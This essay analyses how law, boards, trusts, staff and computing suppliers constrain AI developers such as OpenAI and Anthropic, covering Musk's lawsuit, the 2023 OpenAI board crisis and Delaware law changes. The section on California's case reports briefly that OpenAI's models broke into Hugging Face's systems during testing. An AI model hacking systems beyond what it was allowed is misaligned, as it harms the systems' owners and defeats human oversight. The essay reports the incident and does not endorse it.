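| Event | More than three years before the suit? | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's direct donations stop, 2017 | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI creates its for-profit business, 2019 | Yes | OpenAI |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion, 2023 | No | Musk |

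Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until the 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. The judge had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because that question depended on disputed facts.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome substantive, while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical. The verdict implies that Musk knew enough to sue by 2021, but Molo's description is more accurate on the charity question, because no court has decided whether the founders' early promises created a trust or whether OpenAI broke them.

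Molo said he would appeal, which will be difficult because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" given the evidence for the jury's view.

California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, longer than Musk had, so Rob Bonta could in principle still challenge conduct from 2019. He agreed in 2025 not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, which would make a challenge awkward, but Aguilar and Bracy stress that he agreed on the condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit.

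#### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta has kept investigating OpenAI since the restructuring. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

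In mid-November he sued the Foundation and the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

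In the suit, Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). He could use the same laws against a developer with no charity, such as Anthropic or Meta, if he had similar evidence. California's broader consumer and public safety laws may therefore restrain OpenAI more than its charitable status does.

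Attorneys general can also loosen the terms they have negotiated. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. Members of the public could object, but they probably couldn't stop an attorney general from agreeing to the changes.

### Purpose trusts

Under Delaware law, the document that creates a purpose trust can name someone to enforce it. If nobody suitable is available, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. Anthropic named itself and certain large, long-term shareholders to enforce its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

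Neither the company nor its shareholders are well placed to defend the mission. Anthropic's board decides whether the company sues, and the trustees choose most of the board. If the trustees stopped caring about safety, the directors they had chosen would have to take them to court. Shareholders are more independent, but they would be more likely to sue the trustees for caring too much about safety. The trustees' instruction to combine profit with the mission gives shareholders some basis for such a claim.

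An attorney general could enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust if it were a charity, but a trust that must help a company combine its mission with profit would probably not qualify. Anthropic could instead name an outside enforcer, such as a university or a safety organization, and give it the right to see the trust's records and the money to sue.

### Founders and other controlling shareholders

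A shareholder can usually vote as selfishly as they like. Zuckerberg doesn't have to justify voting down a proposal to end his extra votes. But controlling shareholders have a duty not to use their control to take value from the company or its other shareholders.

Suppose the founder of Larkspur AI makes it pay $500 million for another of his companies, which is worth $300 million. Larkspur's other shareholders can sue, and unless independent people approved the deal, he will have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. If he can't, he may have to give back $200 million.

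Now suppose he orders the release of a dangerous model because it will make Larkspur more valuable. All the shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes, so he has taken nothing from the others. The law on controlling shareholders covers many conflicts between Musk's companies or between Anthropic's founders and their investors, but it mostly doesn't protect people outside the company.

#### Musk's pay at Tesla

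Even within those limits, Delaware's courts have had trouble restraining a powerful founder. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged a 2018 pay package for Musk worth up to $55.8 billion. The Court of Chancery canceled the package in January 2024. It found that Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, had effectively controlled Tesla in the negotiations, and that shareholders had approved the package without enough information from the directors.

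The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla pay package in December 2025. It held that canceling the package was the wrong remedy because it would have left him unpaid for work he had done. It awarded Tesla $1 in damages. The justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had done anything wrong, so the ruling gives little guidance on what counts as control.

#### Delaware's 2025 changes

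By then, Delaware's legislature had changed the rules for future cases. Until 2025, a controlling shareholder who wanted to avoid a full court review of a deal needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. Since March 2025, either one has been enough if the decision-makers are properly informed, except in deals that buy out the public shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026.

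The 2025 law also set the one-third minimum for control through votes and managerial authority, so Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would no longer count as control. Anthropic's Founder LLC has control because it holds 50.1% of the general vote, so its members can't safely arrange a special payment to themselves without one of the two approvals.

Another change limited which company records shareholders can inspect before suing. They can generally see board minutes and papers but not executives' emails. In a dispute about AI safety, the most important evidence might be an engineer's warning that never reached the board.

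### Agreements that bind a board

Founders and investors may want a veto over the board's decisions without putting it in the charter, where a private company's competitors and critics could read it. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis, which later advised Delaware's attorney general on OpenAI, signed an agreement requiring its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decision that covered most of what a board does.

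A pension fund challenged the agreement in 2023, and the Court of Chancery struck down most of its terms in February 2024. The court reasoned that the board must manage the company unless the charter, rather than a private contract, provides otherwise.

Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. Since August 2024, a Delaware corporation has been able to promise a shareholder by contract that it won't take certain actions without that shareholder's consent. The promise can't conflict with the charter or include anything a charter couldn't. Directors still owe their usual duties when they sign such an agreement or carry it out.

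In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling. Because the charter could have contained the same terms, the court ruled that any challenge to the agreement had to come within a reasonable time, and the pension fund had waited about nine years. Musk's claims had also failed because he waited too long, though under different law.

The 2024 change makes OpenAI's private contract giving the Foundation's safety committee an "effective approval right" more legally secure, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But an investor in an AI company could now also get an equally strong veto over model releases or the choice of chief executive, and the public might not learn of it until the company listed its shares.

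### Leaving Delaware

A company can change the state whose law governs it without moving any staff. The board proposes the move and shareholders must approve it, normally by a majority of votes, so Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of the votes, could give that approval alone.

Delaware's courts are unlikely to stop such a move. When the controller of the travel website TripAdvisor wanted to move its incorporation to Nevada, shareholders objected that he would be harder to sue there. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2025, holding that protection from possible future lawsuits wasn't a special benefit that required him to prove the move was fair.

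In Nevada, directors generally owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A 2025 statute narrowed a controlling shareholder's duty, which is now only to refrain from using undue influence to get directors to approve a deal that gives the controller a benefit other shareholders don't share.

Texas also changed its law in 2025 to let a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf. Tesla, which had moved to Texas in 2024, adopted the full 3% almost immediately, so Tornetta, with his nine shares, couldn't bring the same kind of case today.

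SpaceX is also a Texas corporation. The Straits Times put its value at close to $1.95 trillion in November 2026, so a shareholder would need about $58 billion of stock to meet a 3% requirement. Musk would usually be the intended defendant, and very few other shareholders own that much.

OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to leave. OpenAI would probably need the Foundation's approval, because the move would rewrite its charter. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors could refuse to propose the move. Bonta's power over OpenAI also depends less on where the company is incorporated than on its presence in California. OpenAI promised to remain there, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

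### Which promises a court would enforce

Courts are good at enforcing rules about who may vote and whose consent a company needs, but they are much more reluctant to decide whether a model release was good for humanity. If Anthropic's founders refused to seat a director whom the trust had validly elected, any shareholder or director could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who belongs on the board. The court has a fast procedure for such disputes, and the judge would only have to read the charter.

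| Promise | Who could go to court | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust can elect its directors | The trust, or any shareholder or director | Firm |
| OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval for material asset sales | The Foundation, or California's attorney general under the 2025 agreement | Firm, but the Foundation can give its approval |
| OpenAI's charity uses its assets for its mission | The attorneys general | Firm against misuse of money, weak on matters of judgment |
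| Anthropic's trustees serve its mission | Anthropic and some large shareholders | Untested |
| Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI balance profit and mission | Shareholders above the threshold | Weak |
| Meta and SpaceX develop AI carefully | Shareholders, if the board ignored a serious risk to the company | Mostly up to the founder |

The binding promises protect a body's power to act but seldom require it to act. A court would uphold the OpenAI Foundation's right to replace the company's board, but it would be very unlikely to order the Foundation to replace directors for taking too many risks. The same is true of Anthropic's trust.

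Anthropic and OpenAI could strengthen the balancing duty without waiting for a legislature. The Delaware Code allows a charter to treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. The charter could also require regular outside assessments of the company's progress. The risk of damages might lead some good candidates to refuse to join the board and make the remaining directors too cautious to make any difficult decision. A narrower version could expose directors to damages only when they release a model without considering the company's own safety findings. A court could check this without deciding how dangerous the model was.

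## Pressure from staff, funders and computing suppliers

Even if a court upholds a board's right to dismiss a chief executive, it can't make the staff work for the replacement. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, although they still had all their legal powers.

### OpenAI's board crisis, day by day

At the time, a majority of the charity's directors could remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He thought it was impossible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

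Three directors left during 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever remained, with three independent directors: Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Sutskever and the three independents made up a majority of four on the six-member board.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

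On Friday, November 17, the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports. OpenAI (2023) said it dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman then quit the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning.

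By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers preparing the papers for a new company for people leaving OpenAI, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. That weekend, OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Lopatto (2026) reports that Toner testified the merger was "an option worth considering". Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

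On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board declared that it "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. According to The Verge (2026), Murati had texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, apparently the board's statement. The same day, Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

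By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that investors were exploring legal action.

On Tuesday morning, Microsoft publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined it. At 10 p.m. that day in California, OpenAI announced that Altman would return (Tech Brew, 2023). D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the other two seats went to Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman didn't immediately get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

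### What the staff had at stake

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. The sale was back on after he returned, and Heeter and Clark put its size at up to $1 billion, and possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average.

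Microsoft's offer made it easier for OpenAI staff to leave. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That was about a third of OpenAI's valuation. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

The employees may have been sincere even though they had money at stake. They had heard almost nothing about why Altman was gone, and many presumably thought the board was wrecking a company they believed in. Nobody knows how many would have left, and the letter is weaker evidence than its 97% signing rate suggests, because signing carried little risk and refusing may have been awkward.

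### The directors' accounts

McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure but relied on managers to keep the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She and other directors heard that, after the board dismissed Altman, he and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup".

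Toner said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" because it made the employees' threat to leave more credible and gave Altman more power to demand his job back. She also acknowledged that the board hadn't heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or consulted any investor.

Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had relied on Murati's accounts without checking them with the other people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He told the jury that he later voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called the vote "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

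The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the old directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and hadn't expected to destabilize the company.

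WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's memo, which accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The two explanations may conflict less than they seem to, since a board can't judge whether a model is safe if it can't believe its chief executive. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

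### A failed structure or a badly used power?

Lawfare describes the episode as a "failure of the nonprofit board model" and argues that overseers need more protection from the profit motive. There is good support for this argument, since the directors used their clearest power and Microsoft, which had no vote, helped to reverse the result. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. He said he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think the challenge was safety. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones, but they did so while facing the loss of nearly all the staff.

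The other reading is that the board's power to dismiss Altman worked, but the directors used it badly. They did remove him, and no court reinstated him. They could have checked their evidence, heard his answer, explained the decision to staff and found an interim chief executive who supported it. If 30% of employees had threatened to leave instead of 97%, the board could probably have kept to its decision.

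Both readings are partly right, but better preparation would not have removed the main problem, which was that Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and could afford to hire everyone who knew how to develop it. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That is true in principle of a charity meant to benefit humanity, but if the directors had let OpenAI collapse, its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which no charity controlled.

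Preparation also carried a risk, because the more people the directors consulted, the more likely Altman was to hear of the plan and organize against it. A board can reduce this risk by agreeing on a procedure and an emergency successor long before it wants to dismiss anyone.

### How Microsoft got Inflection's team without buying it

Four months after offering to hire OpenAI's staff, Microsoft made a deal with Inflection and hired most of the startup's roughly 70 people. Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million, of which $620 million was for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The deal didn't change who could choose Inflection's directors or change its rules, but most of the team that made those rights valuable now worked for Microsoft.

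Investors might have approved this deal even if they had held a veto broad enough to cover it, because Inflection reportedly used the license fee to give them a modest return. Blocking it would have required a veto held by someone with no financial stake in the company.

Suppose Larkspur's trust could block any license that gives another developer a copy of the model weights. A competitor offers $500 million for the license and jobs for all 100 researchers, and the trust refuses. The competitor can still hire the researchers, because California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. It doesn't get the weights, and Larkspur can sue if the researchers take trade secrets.

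The trust has kept a possibly dangerous model from spreading, which may be a large benefit. But Larkspur has lost $500 million and has nobody to build the next model. No founding term could have kept Inflection's staff from leaving, but a veto over licensing could have kept its technology from Microsoft. A ban on waiving legal claims without independent consent could also have made hiring the staff riskier for Microsoft.

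### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Microsoft had a license, money and the computers OpenAI ran on. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive testified that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit business and held effective approval rights over major transactions, but had never refused a request. Microsoft could also place its own employees inside OpenAI, at first 20 and eventually one for every ten OpenAI employees. These Microsoft employees would have made it easier for the company to carry on without OpenAI.

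OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. A new agreement in spring 2026 let it offer its products on any cloud platform, and Amazon soon began selling access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI also lost some leverage, because the agreement removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. OpenAI still has to honor its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud services.

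Anthropic has more suppliers, and several of them own part of it. Seven companies bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale alongside the IPO, and five of them already sold it chips or computing, directly or through partners, Zinner reports. The main relationships overlap like this:

| Company | Its shares in Anthropic | What else it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Computing |
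| Google | 13.4%, including about $10 billion of stock bought at the IPO | Computing, and up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets conditions |
| AMD | $2.5 billion of stock bought at the IPO | Chips, and up to $2.5 billion more in financing as deliveries reach milestones |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock bought at the IPO | Computing equipment, and loans to help pay for it |

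The shares these suppliers bought at the IPO carry no general vote, but their contracts with Anthropic determine when it can draw the financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

A computing supplier that owns shares in an AI company has a reason not to cut it off. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Google's stake in Anthropic is worth about $200 billion, and cutting off Anthropic's computing would destroy some of that value. A threat to do so would be more believable if Anthropic's board were holding back a profitable model, because Google would already be losing money as a shareholder.

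### What a board can refuse

A board can refuse a supplier's demand if the company can survive until it finds a replacement. Suppose Larkspur would lose *L* dollars a month without any computing. A supplier providing a fraction *f* of its capacity gives *N* months' notice, and replacing that capacity takes *T* months. If the losses are proportional, Larkspur needs a reserve of about:

*L* × *f* × (*T* − *N*)

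If Larkspur's only computing supplier left on three months' notice and finding a replacement took nine, Larkspur would have a six-month gap, which could cost it $300 million at $50 million a month. If three suppliers each provided a third of the capacity, losing one would cost $100 million. If the only supplier had to give nine months' notice, Larkspur would need no reserve to cover a gap.

On this test, Anthropic could probably refuse a demand from SpaceX. PitchBook's highest estimate for the cost of an emergency move is $5 billion, less than 5% of the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from its IPO and private sale. Losing Google or Amazon would presumably be much harder.

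Contractual commitments may restrict a board more than any threat does. Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026. If its directors withdrew its main models for six months, it would still owe roughly $35 billion for that period while losing much of its revenue. The IPO money could cover this once, but the directors have agreed to roughly $900 billion of commitments over a longer period, which the company can probably pay only if it keeps growing.

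Lenders can be more dangerous to a company than suppliers. If the company misses a payment, they may be able to demand the whole loan at once or seize the collateral, which could include its model weights. The board can therefore refuse a lender's demands only while the company can keep making its payments.

### Founding terms that could help

A company's charter could require a cash reserve large enough to cover its bills during a long pause. The evidence that reserves help is indirect. The New York Times Company got through the financial crisis without giving up control because the amount it needed was small enough to borrow. However, a reserve would not have matched Microsoft's $29 billion offer. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is now worth close to $200 billion, but it consists of OpenAI shares, which would lose value in the kind of crisis a reserve is meant to cover.

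Staff votes might have made OpenAI's 2023 crisis worse for the board, since nearly all employees sided with Altman, but a secret ballot would measure opinion better than a letter circulating among colleagues. A director elected by the staff might still have helped by telling the other directors how employees would react. Employees elect some of the people who oversee Bosch and Novo Nordisk, so electing directors this way is workable, but nobody has tested it in a dispute over a dangerous AI model. Anthropic's employee stock gives staff a narrower power, which is to vote alongside the founders on whether to overrule the trust.

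Using several computing suppliers is the protection against supplier pressure with the clearest support. OpenAI negotiated its way out of an exclusive arrangement, and Anthropic can withstand the loss of at least one of its suppliers. A charter can forbid exclusive computing contracts and require long notice periods, but suppliers will charge for both. A charter also can't protect the company from a demand that all its suppliers share, such as faster growth.

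Conditions on licenses address the Inflection problem most directly. A charter could require independent consent before anyone outside the company gets a copy of the weights, except cloud providers that only run the model for customers. Each license could also end automatically if the licensee hired more than, say, a fifth of the company's researchers within a year. Lawyers would need to draft this term carefully because competition law restricts no-hire agreements, and a large buyer might refuse to sign. Before its listing, Anthropic had a weaker rule in its charter that required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice alone would have given Inflection's directors time to object, but no power to stop the license.
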